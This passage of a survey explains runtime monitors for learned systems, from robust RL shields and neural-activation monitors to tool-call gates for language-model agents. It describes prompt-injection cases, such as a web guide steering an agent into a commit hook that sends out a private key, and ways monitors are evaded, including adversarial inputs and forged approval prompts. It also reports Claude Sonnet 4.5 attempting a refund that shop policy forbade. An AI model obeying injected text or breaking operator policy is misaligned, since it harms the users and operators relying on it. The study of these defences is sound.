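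In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) examined the case where engineers have to estimate the model's probabilities from data. Their shield keeps a risk budget, the probability of a violation that it may still allow. It accepts an action only if the expected risk afterwards fits within the budget.

For example, suppose a shield may allow an action only if the risk of a violation is at most 5%. The action leads either to a harmless state, from which the risk is 1%, or to a dangerous one, from which it is 30%. In 20 trials, the action led to the dangerous state twice. If the shield takes this 10% as the true probability, the expected risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, and it allows the action. But a standard 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 20 extends to about 32%, which would make the expected risk about 10%. A robust shield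 uses this worst case and blocks the action. After 2,000 trials with 200 bad outcomes, the interval extends only to about 11.4%, so the worst-case risk is 4.3% and the robust shield also allows the action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared both approaches on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields that relied on point estimates often earned high rewards, but with small or moderate samples they frequently missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met it but earned lower rewards when data were scarce. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, however, too few samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the requirement. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to measure small risks precisely. The stronger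 evidence for robust shields is therefore the accompanying proof that they meet the required safety level with a chosen confidence.

That proof also requires the engineer either to know in advance which outcomes are possible or to assume a minimum probability for each, because sampling alone can't show that an event never happens. The method needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took theirs from a simulator. For a real vehicle, a guarantee based on simulated samples would hold on the actual road only as far as the simulation matches it.

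### Holding effects back

A monitor for a language-model agent can often wait before it intervenes, but a single action may not show whether it is harmful. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that sets up a software project by following a guide from the web. The guide tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone commits (records) a change, and the script tries to send the user's private key to an attacker. Many projects use scripts that run on each commit, so refusing to install them would interfere with ordinary work.

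Kairos, the monitor that Hempel and colleagues built, can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision. In this case, it defers the decision by writing the script to a temporary layer over the real files, and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits a change, the script runs and tries to send the key. Kairos refuses the request and, based on this evidence, discards the script, which never reached the real project. Tether also runs commands on a disposable copy, but it decides after each command, while Kairos can keep an effect pending through several later steps.

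The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and all its file changes and network requests pass through the monitor. Kairos handles them in three ways:

- It stages file changes in the temporary layer, where the agent can use them.
- It stalls requests that change something elsewhere, if the agent can continue without the real answer. The agent receives a stand-in reply.
- It decides immediately on requests whose answer the agent needs, such as fetching a web page.

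A written policy makes most of the decisions and defers uncertain cases to a reviewer, which can be a language model or a person. The reviewer can release a deferred effect but cannot override a refusal. The reviewer must decide by the end of the task, or sooner if the agent is about to send out something based on a stand-in reply.

After a monitor discards an effect, the model's text may still report that the request succeeded. Kairos therefore notifies the agent of the effects it withheld and instructs it to continue with the rest of the task.

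This is consistent with Ray's theorem that a gate on irreversible tool calls can enforce only safety properties, because the theorem assumes that the gate must decide on each call when the agent proposes it. Kairos can delay its decision on any effect it can hold, since a pending effect is still reversible, and so it works like an edit automaton. The theorem's limit still applies to releasing the effect, which is final. If the script had been written to wait until the following week before doing anything, Kairos would have had to decide without seeing it try to send the key.

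Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos against prompt injection on three sets of simulated office and assistant tasks. In AutoDojo, the attacker rewrites its injected instructions over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, Kairos | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended | Tasks completed without an attack, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
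| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

On AgentDojo, a strict version that refused every uncertain effect stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks. Deferring decisions and consulting a language model together therefore doubled the number of tasks the agent could complete. Hempel and colleagues did not test a version that consulted the model immediately instead of deferring decisions, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

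Waiting can also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks under attack with Kairos, compared with 55.5% undefended. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%, because later steps often depended on an effect that had not yet happened.

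These benchmarks use simulated tools, so an adapter passed the tool calls to Kairos in place of real file changes and network traffic. The benchmarks therefore tested Kairos's decisions but not the virtual machine around the agent. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They measured the delay separately on the real mechanism and found it was about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request.

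### Effects that cannot wait

Kairos cannot hold back a request whose answer the agent needs for its next step. The agent can't work with an invented bank balance or summarise a web page it hasn't fetched. The monitor has to decide whether to allow such a request before sending it, because the address alone can leak a secret.

Kairos can hold a payment while the assistant files the invoice, but not while the assistant waits for the plumber's bank to confirm the payment. Some offers also expire while a request is held. If Kairos holds a request to book the last seat on a flight, someone else may take the seat even though the stand-in reply reported success.

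Kairos releases two other kinds of output without holding them. It passes the agent's replies straight to the user, and Hempel and colleagues treat harm from the text of those replies as out of scope. It also releases everything sent to the company that runs the language model, which they assume does not cooperate with the attacker.

Physical movement cannot be staged either. An engineer can simulate a turn before the car makes it, but the simulation is another model of the environment and may be wrong about conditions such as ice on the road.

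## Monitors that watch a neural network

The switch to a fallback controller depends on distances that may come from a neural network. A monitor cannot check directly whether the network has overlooked a pedestrian, because nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like in an image.

Monitors for neural networks usually check data instead of behaviour, as Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) put it in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*. The monitor tests whether a new input, or the network's internal response to it, resembles what engineers recorded during training. Code can decide this condition exactly, but the condition is only a proxy for whether the network is right.

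These networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and many apply a function called ReLU to the result, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given image, each neuron produces one number. Monitors usually watch layers close to the output, where the numbers reflect larger features of the scene. Raw pixels are less useful because two photographs of the same pedestrian can differ in almost every pixel.

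### On-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each neuron is on (positive) or off (zero). They build the monitor after training has finished:

1. Run the training images through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. Write the state of the watched layer for each image as a string of ones and zeros, and add the string to a set for that class.
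3. Enlarge each set with every string that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. The number of differing positions is the Hamming distance.
4. In operation, compute the string for each new image, and raise an alarm if it is not in the set for the class that the network chose.

With three neurons and γ = 1, the stored string 001 also admits 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons, a single string has 40 neighbours at distance one and 780 at distance two, so a plain list would soon become unwieldy. Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph with a yes-or-no branch for each neuron, in which strings share common branches. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many strings the set contains. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor watches only the neurons that most influence the class.

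They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19% of the 10,000 test images. Converted from percentages to counts, their results are:

| γ | Images flagged | Errors among them | Share of the 119 errors missed | Share of correct images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 31% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 63% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 84% | 0.4% |

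At γ = 2, an alarm is much more informative than the lack of one. The network was wrong on almost a third of the images that the monitor flagged. Its error rate on the images that the monitor passed was 1.01%, barely lower than without a monitor.

On German traffic signs, the team built a monitor for the stop sign only. At γ = 3 it flagged 4.58% of images, and 54.54% of those were errors. These percentages fit a test set of 240 images with 11 flagged, 6 of them errors, which is too few to estimate a rate precisely.

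Cheng and colleagues emphasize that an alarm is always genuine, in the sense that no correctly classified training image of that class had a pattern within the chosen distance. This is certain, even if road conditions change. But the method doesn't provide soundness as defined for reference monitors, because it guarantees nothing about what the monitor lets through.

### Boxes around neuron values

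An on-off pattern doesn't record how strongly a neuron responds. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead stores, for each class, the lowest and highest value that each neuron reached on correctly classified training images. Each class's ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron.

For example, a monitor might watch two neurons. Across the training images that the network correctly classified as pedestrians, the first neuron's value ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and the second's from 0.0 to 0.5. The network then classifies a new image as a pedestrian, with neuron values of 0.5 and 0.8. The monitor raises an alarm because the second value is above 0.5. An on-off monitor would have accepted this image if any of those training images had switched both neurons on.

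The next image shows a post box. The network also classifies it as a pedestrian, with values (0.5, 0.3). Both values are within their ranges, so the monitor accepts the wrong classification.

One reason is that the box includes combinations that never occurred in training. For example, the training values might form two groups, one with the first neuron between 0.2 and 0.3 and the second between 0.4 and 0.5, and another with the first between 0.8 and 0.9 and the second between 0.0 and 0.1. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort the values into clusters and draw a separate box around each. The post box image would then fall outside both boxes and raise an alarm. A misclassified image at (0.85, 0.05) would still pass because, as they acknowledge, a point inside a box does not necessarily belong to the box's class.

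A box needs only two numbers per neuron. Checking an image took less than a millisecond, while the on-off method ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections (digits, clothing, small photographs and traffic signs) and tested them on all the classes. They compared boxes with a simpler monitor that rejects an image when the network's own confidence is below 90% or 99%. That monitor did poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes, because the network's confidence was often just as high for images of classes left out of training.

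Some false alarms came from boxes that were slightly too tight. In a test on digits with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. Adding the test images to the data used to build the boxes also removed them, but this was inevitable, since a box contains every point used to build it.

Wu and colleagues add a second set of boxes, drawn around the values of training images that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts an input that is only in a "correct" box, reports uncertainty if the input is in boxes of both kinds, and rejects everything else. If the training data had included a few misclassified post boxes, the monitor could now report uncertainty for the point (0.5, 0.3). In tests with 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, the monitors rarely rejected a digit but accepted many pictures of clothing, because the boxes were too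 large. Smaller clusters reduced these misses, but if they were so small that each box contained a single training image, the monitor would reject almost anything new.

### Allowing for small changes in the input

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, reports that such monitors could raise false alarms when used on a laboratory race track instead of standard image datasets. Small changes in the light during the day could push neuron values just outside the stored set, even though nothing unusual was on the track. Cheng considered a false-alarm rate such as 1% unacceptable for automated driving.

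The remedy is to store a range of values for each training image instead of a single value. The engineer chooses a limit Δ on how much any pixel may change, and interval arithmetic carries this uncertainty through the network. For example, if an input to a neuron is between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight is 2, its contribution is between 0.8 and 1.2. Repeating this layer by layer gives bounds that contain each watched neuron's value under every permitted change. If such changes to the training image that set the first neuron's upper limit of 0.9 could raise the neuron's value to 0.96, the limit rises to 0.96. In an on-off monitor, a neuron that could be on or off counts as matching both.

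So an input never raises an alarm if some training image is within Δ of it at every pixel. On the race track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of inputs and the robust version on 0.125%, and the robust version detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but gave hardly any warnings.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.125% is high for a car. If a camera takes 30 images a second and false alarms are spread evenly over time, there would be one about every 27 seconds, compared with every 5 seconds at the higher rate. A designer could hardly hand control to a fallback each time.

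### Results on harder images

More recent monitors produce a score instead of an alarm. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) counts how many neurons are outside their limits, or adds up how far outside they are, and takes the lowest result across the boxes. In the two-neuron example, the point (0.5, 0.8) has a count of 1 and a distance of 0.3. The operator can then choose the score that triggers an alarm.

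They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Perfect separation gives 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes:

| Familiar images | AUROC against very different images, such as digits and textures | AUROC against similar photographs |
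|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.0% | 77.5% |

In the hardest case, the monitor ranked almost a quarter of the pairs incorrectly. The best choice of layers also depended on the type of unfamiliar image. For CIFAR-100, using three earlier layers as well as the one just before the output raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 83.5% to 90.0% for very different images, but lowered it from 79.6% to 77.1% for similar ones. The earlier layers capture simple features such as edges. Textures and digits differ from photographs of animals in these features, but other photographs of animals do not.

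*RangeAD* (2026) sets the limits after excluding a small share of the training values, such as the most extreme 1% or 0.1%. This prevents one odd training image from widening a range, as it can when the limits are the minimum and maximum. The ranges are tighter, but by design some ordinary inputs will now fall outside them.

Any such figure depends on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives this as a reason safety engineers need standard test sets for data other than images, and notes that neural networks lack the theoretical guarantees that certification requires. Choosing inputs is particularly difficult for language models, because they are trained on such a wide range of text that truly unfamiliar examples are hard to find. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment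 Failure in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by removing all examples of certain failures from the data used to train new monitors, then measuring how many of those failures the monitors catch at a low false alarm rate.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A monitor could recognize every unfamiliar input and still be a poor guide to errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three questions that research on such monitors often mixes up:

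- Is the system operating under the conditions it was designed for?
- Does the input resemble the training data?
- Is the network's answer correct?

Networks often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and also fail on familiar ones. Dario and colleagues, citing earlier work by Guerin and others, call unfamiliarity "at best, a rough proxy" for error. The digit experiment supports this. At γ = 0, the network classified 684 of the 766 flagged images correctly, and at γ = 2, 100 of its 119 errors had familiar patterns.

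Dario and colleagues built a monitor for each question, for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first compares the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach path. This is an ordinary rule that engineers can verify, provided the sensors are right. The second compares four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, with their ranges in training. The third draws boxes around neuron values from correct detections. Even the first two questions can have different answers for the same image, since only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in the dataset they used came from within the permitted approach path. They removed the rest before training.

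The test images had added blur, fog or noise but kept the same recorded position, so the first monitor could not detect the change. The monitors' scores depended on the network's errors rather than on how unfamiliar the images were. Rejecting a foggy image counted in a monitor's favor if the network got the runway wrong, and against the monitor if the network got it right.

Another way to approach the third question is to look for the features on which the answer depends. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if those features are missing from the network's internal state. They can be missing even when the image looks normal and the network gives a confident answer. Their presence is a more relevant substitute than general resemblance, but it does not prove that the network used them correctly.

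The difference between an unfamiliar input and a wrong classification matters most when someone tries to exploit it. In an adversarial attack, an attacker makes small, often invisible changes to an input so that the network misclassifies it. Dario and colleagues list these attacks among the errors that occur on familiar inputs. An attacker who has a copy of the network and the monitor can search for a change that produces the wrong class while keeping every neuron within its limits. The box consists of simple inequalities, which are easy to add to such a search.

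Cheng's robust monitor cannot raise an alarm if an attacker changes each pixel of a training image by no more than Δ, whatever the network then outputs. Separate boxes for each class would weaken this effect, because the altered image would have to fit the boxes of the wrong class to avoid an alarm. The tolerance that prevents alarms when the daylight changes also means that this kind of monitor is not a defence against small deliberate changes.

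### Predicting a violation of a real specification

Engineers can specify much of what the whole vehicle must do, such as staying in its lane, even though nobody can specify "pedestrian". In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that failures of learned components are so easy to find that a perfect component is not a realistic aim. They propose guarantees about how often failures occur.

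*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives such a guarantee for rules in signal temporal logic. The monitor uses a learned model to predict the rest of the run, then computes the rule's robustness score, the margin by which the predicted run satisfies the rule. Because the prediction may be wrong, the monitor must also determine how much of that margin is reliable.

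Conformal prediction answers this by looking at the size of past errors. An engineer collects *k* calibration runs that played no part in training the predictor, and computes for each the predicted margin minus the true one. A large positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic. For a permitted failure probability δ, the engineer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

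*p* = ⌈(*k* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error *C*. The error on a new run is then at most *C* with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof assumes only that the *k* old errors and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *k* + 1, so the probability that it is among the *p* smallest is at least *p*/(*k* + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. The predictor can be any neural network, though an inaccurate one will give a large *C*. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, which implies exchangeability.

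With 99 calibration drives and δ = 5%, *p* is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 2.1 metres, the monitor gives the all-clear for "stay at least 10 metres behind the car ahead" only when the predicted margin is more than 2.1 metres. This δ requires at least 19 calibration drives. With 18, *p* would be 19, but there would be only 18 errors, so the monitor could never give the all-clear.

The 5% applies to all runs together, including those without an all-clear. If the monitor gave the all-clear in only a tenth of runs, the guarantee would allow half of those to end in a violation, which is still 5% of the total. The probability also averages over possible sets of calibration runs, so an engineer with an unlucky set may do worse.

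Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulators. In the first, an F-16 had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs, none of the 100 test runs ended in a violation after an all-clear, and the prediction error was within *C* in 96. In the second, two learned controllers had to keep a car within 2.25 metres of the centre of its lane in a long bend. With 200 calibration runs, one controller had one false all-clear in 100 runs and the other had none, and the error was within *C* in 95 runs for each.

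They also describe an indirect method, which puts a safety margin around the predicted state at each future moment and evaluates the rule for the worst case within those margins. This can show which part of a rule is at risk. But it must divide δ among all the moments, so for the aircraft's 200 time steps it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs instead of 19. It was also more cautious than the direct method in the aircraft test.

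Exchangeability fails when the new run differs systematically from the old ones. If the calibration drives took place in summer, the errors on an icy road may exceed *C* much more than 5% of the time, and the formula does not detect this. A change to the controller also makes the old errors unreliable. An attacker breaks the assumption by choosing the run in which the predictor does worst.

### Monitoring rates

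Some specifications concern how often something happens, so no single decision can violate them. For example, a group fairness rule might require a bank's approval rates for two groups of applicants to differ by at most 5 percentage points. A monitor can check this using only the decisions and each applicant's group, without a formula for a good loan decision.

But the monitor has to allow for chance. If the network approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 48 of 100 from the other, the difference is 12 points, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 26. The monitor should report "not yet known", since the true difference could be within the limit. If the rates stay the same after 1,000 applicants from each group, the interval narrows to about 8 to 16 points, and the monitor can report a violation.

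Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at each check, so a monitor that recalculates it after every decision has many chances to be wrong. One simple solution is to schedule ten checks and use a 99.5% interval for each, which keeps the probability that any of them is wrong at or below 5%. After 1,000 applicants per group, the 99.5% interval still runs from about 6 to 18 points, so the violation remains clear. The calculation assumes that applicants are independent and that approval rates do not change during the period.

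Other definitions of fairness compare error rates, which can't be calculated without the correct answers. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies and industry publications in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and noted that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running. Operators therefore track drift, a change in the distribution of inputs or predictions, as a stand-in for accuracy. This has the same weakness as checking single images for familiarity, because inputs can change without causing errors. The review also found that accuracy and drift receive much more attention than responsible use, which includes fairness. For loans, some correct answers never become available, because a bank cannot observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

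## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

A monitor for an image classifier has to rely on proxies such as how familiar an input is. A language-model agent also runs on a neural network, but ordinary code can check the name and arguments of its tool calls against a list or a limit. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls for this reason, and because all of an agent's external effects occur through them.

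The harness, which is ordinary software, runs the model's tool calls. It doesn't run a call that a gate blocks, whatever the model's reasoning. The gate therefore requires no assumptions about the model, although scripts can still get around a gate that checks only the text of a call.

### Rules in the prompt

The simplest alternative is to write the rule into the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer.

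The shop's rules allow refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rule in its prompt but attempted the PayPal refund. Across 17 scenarios in which a shop customer sought something the policies forbade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies in only 4, and GPT-5 followed them in 12. With ordinary customers, both models followed the shop's policies in over 90% of tasks and the airline's in about 70%.

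Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such rules more reliably. But a high success rate in tests does not guarantee that the next call will comply.

### One transfer in three rule languages

Suppose again that the office assistant has already paid the plumber $300 today and proposes `transfer(to="plumber", amount=250)`, which would break policy B's $500 limit. Developers can write rules like policy B in several languages, which differ in how much they can express about earlier calls.

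Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, divide each rule into a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In their language, policy B looks like this:

```
rule @daily_limit
trigger
    Transfer
check
    over_daily_limit
enforce
    stop
end
```

The condition `over_daily_limit` is the name of a Python function that the developer supplies. In simplified form:

```
def over_daily_limit(call, ledger, today):
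    paid = sum(p.amount for p in ledger
               if p.to == call.to and p.day == today)
    return paid + call.amount > 500
```

The proposed call would bring the total to $550, so the function returns true and the response `stop` ends the task before the transfer happens. A rule can also require the user's approval, run a predefined action, or send the model a description of the violation so that it can choose a different action. Relying on the user's approval would weaken policy B, because the employee could then approve a payment above the limit.

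AgentSpec gives each condition the user's request and a record of the current task, but that record is too short to check policy B. If the assistant paid $300 in a morning task and $250 in an afternoon one, neither task's record would show a total above $500. The function above therefore reads a ledger that covers the whole day.

AgentSpec allows any call that triggers no rule. Progent does the opposite and blocks any call that no rule permits, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Its rules specify a tool and conditions on the arguments. For the request "pay the plumber's invoice", the policy might be:

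- allow `read_file` if the path is `invoice.pdf`
- allow `transfer` if the recipient is the plumber and the amount is at most $500

With the doctored invoice from the earlier example, Progent blocks the email to the stranger because no rule permits `send_email`. But it allows the $250 transfer, because the rule applies to each call separately and $250 is below the $500 limit. To enforce policy B, the limit would have to fall to $200 after the first payment.

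In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as tool results arrive. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together, then compares the old policy with the new one. If the new policy permits only calls that the old one already permitted, Progent applies it automatically. If it permits additional calls, someone has to approve it. An update that swaps one permission for another must also require approval, or an attacker could use it to gain a new permission.

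Lowering the limit from $500 to $200 needs no approval because it permits no new calls. Raising the limit again the next morning would require approval. But nothing forces the model to propose the lower limit, so this version of policy B still depends on a language model.

The solver ensures that the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval, even if an injected instruction misleads the model that writes the policy. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. The operator can refuse every expansion, send each one to a person, or approve them all, which would remove the protection. In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6% of updates needed approval. A person reviewing these updates still has to recognise an attacker's request. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts, and other work in which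 overloaded reviewers approved requests without reading them properly.

### Checking a call as the model writes it

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, handles rules about the order of calls. For example, its rule `Before` can require that the agent has successfully looked up a customer's identity before it opens an order, and that the order belongs to that customer. Rules can also refer to data held by the tools. Policy B then becomes a condition on every transfer:

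```
state(paid_today(to)) + amount <= 500
```

The developer of the payment tool supplies the function `paid_today`, which reads the payment records. When the assistant proposes the $250 transfer, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. None can, because the total is already $550. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds a compliant continuation, so it also rejects the call if the solver times out.

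If Agent-C can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, it can discard the rejected call back to the tool's name and have the model write a different one. Commercial providers usually do not reveal all these probabilities, so for their models Agent-C has to request a whole new response. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it gives the model an error message. A replacement call satisfies the rules but may not be what the user wanted. For instance, the model might transfer $200, which is within the limit but leaves part of the plumber's invoice unpaid.

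Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Both enforced every rule, so an ordinary gate, which requests a new response, can give the same guarantee as rewriting part of the call. However, rewriting used up to 54% less output text, and the agent completed 42.1% of the shop tasks instead of 36.5%.

Agent-C also has a rule called `After`, which could express policy D, that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. This doesn't contradict Ray's theorem that gates can enforce only safety properties, though Ray counts Agent-C among such gates. Agent-C assumes that every session ends, and its guarantee for whole sessions covers only those that end with all rules satisfied. If the assistant tries to finish while a confirmation is missing, Agent-C ends the session with an error. The plumber already has the money by then, so Agent-C detects the violation but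 doesn't prevent it.

Another assumption is that no other process changes the tools' data. If two assistants each propose to pay the plumber $150 at the same time, both checks may find a total of $300 and allow the payments, bringing the day's total to $600. To prevent this, the payment tool would have to check the total and make the payment in a single step.

### Cedar

Firms can also use a general-purpose authorization language to make the decision. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, bases its policies on one such language, Cedar. Errico lists Cedar as a possible policy engine in a specification for agent monitors, but notes that it does not itself intercept calls, keep a history of the session or record decisions. Other software has to do this. For policy B, that software would keep each recipient's total and pass it to Cedar with the proposed transfer. An error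 in the total would lead to a wrong decision even if the Cedar policy was correct.

### How AgentDojo scores a defence

Much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks on which Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos. AgentDojo simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a team chat, each with tools that read and change stored data. The paper *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests.

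Each security test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. In an example from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the user wants a summary of unread emails forwarded to a team leader, and the attacker wants the calendar sent to an outside server. The attacker's instructions appear where a stranger's text naturally would, such as in the body of an email.

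After the run, ordinary code inspects the stored data to check whether the attack succeeded, for instance whether the money moved, and whether the user's task was completed. Both can happen in the same run, and the user may then notice nothing wrong. A defence needs to score well on both measures.

AgentDojo's developers acknowledged that its original attacks are "relatively simple". The attacks are also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the defence and try again, as the attacker in AutoDojo does. The benchmark is also limited because agents sometimes need to follow instructions they find in data, such as a to-do list from a colleague. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) describes, includes both helpful and harmful instructions from third parties.

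### What the tests found

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained task success on both. Progent's 1.0% on AgentDojo is lower than the 2.7% for Kairos, but the agent it was tested on was also less vulnerable without a defence, so these figures don't show which defence is more effective.

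Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs Python programs. The agent received 750 risky instructions directly from the user. Their results table shows that the agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, but this matches the table only if two categories are excluded. In those categories, the agent's programs did not contain the requested fault. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. They had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests covered.

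In a separate test with a simulated household robot, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with agents that had no gate. These are their results for the shop, with 17 attack scenarios and 115 ordinary tasks:

| Model | Gate | Attack success | Task success |
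|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 13.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 2.0% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 29.4% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 3.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 0% | 73.6% |

The attackers were dishonest customers who followed prewritten scripts, so they did not adapt to the gate. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also broke a policy. Agent-C's 0% attack success rate therefore follows from its guarantee, if the formal rules match the written policies.

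AgentSpec's lower scores may partly reflect the rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for it. The conditions in AgentSpec's rules are Python functions, so a developer could have them read the shop's database, as Agent-C does. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 333 seconds on average without a gate, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. AgentSpec's own checks take only milliseconds, so most of its extra 76 seconds probably came from the model retrying after AgentSpec refused a tool call.

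### When a gate raises task success

Agents completed more tasks when a gate could refuse their calls, partly because Kamath and colleagues did not count a task as a success if the agent broke a policy to complete it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found a similar gain in *Reason Less, Verify More* and examined where it came from.

The experiments used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which success depends on the final state of the database. Its tools carry out any well-formed call. For example, the cancellation tool might check that a booking exists but not whether the airline's policy allows the customer to cancel it. An agent can therefore make a forbidden change without receiving an error message. In 78% of the failures of GPT-4o mini, the weaker model tested, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

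Reddy and colleagues added four gates that read the database before each change. The gates checked eligibility for cancellation, baggage allowances, the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it. When a gate blocked a call, it returned the reason to the agent. Over 250 runs, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repeat with 750 new runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

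The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused at least one call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, though that increase could be due to chance. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, so the task fails even if the agent does everything else correctly. If a gate refuses the cancellation, the agent can still find a permitted solution.

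In one task, the customer made false claims to obtain a cancellation. The gate used the facts in the database instead, and the agent succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with at most 1 in 16 without the gate. But a refusal doesn't always help. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times.

This kind of gain requires tools that accept forbidden calls, rules that code can check against the database, and tasks that lead the agent to break those rules. The shop tools in the same benchmark already reject many forbidden calls. In eight shop tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when gates were added. The drop could be chance, though one faulty gate also blocked some valid calls.

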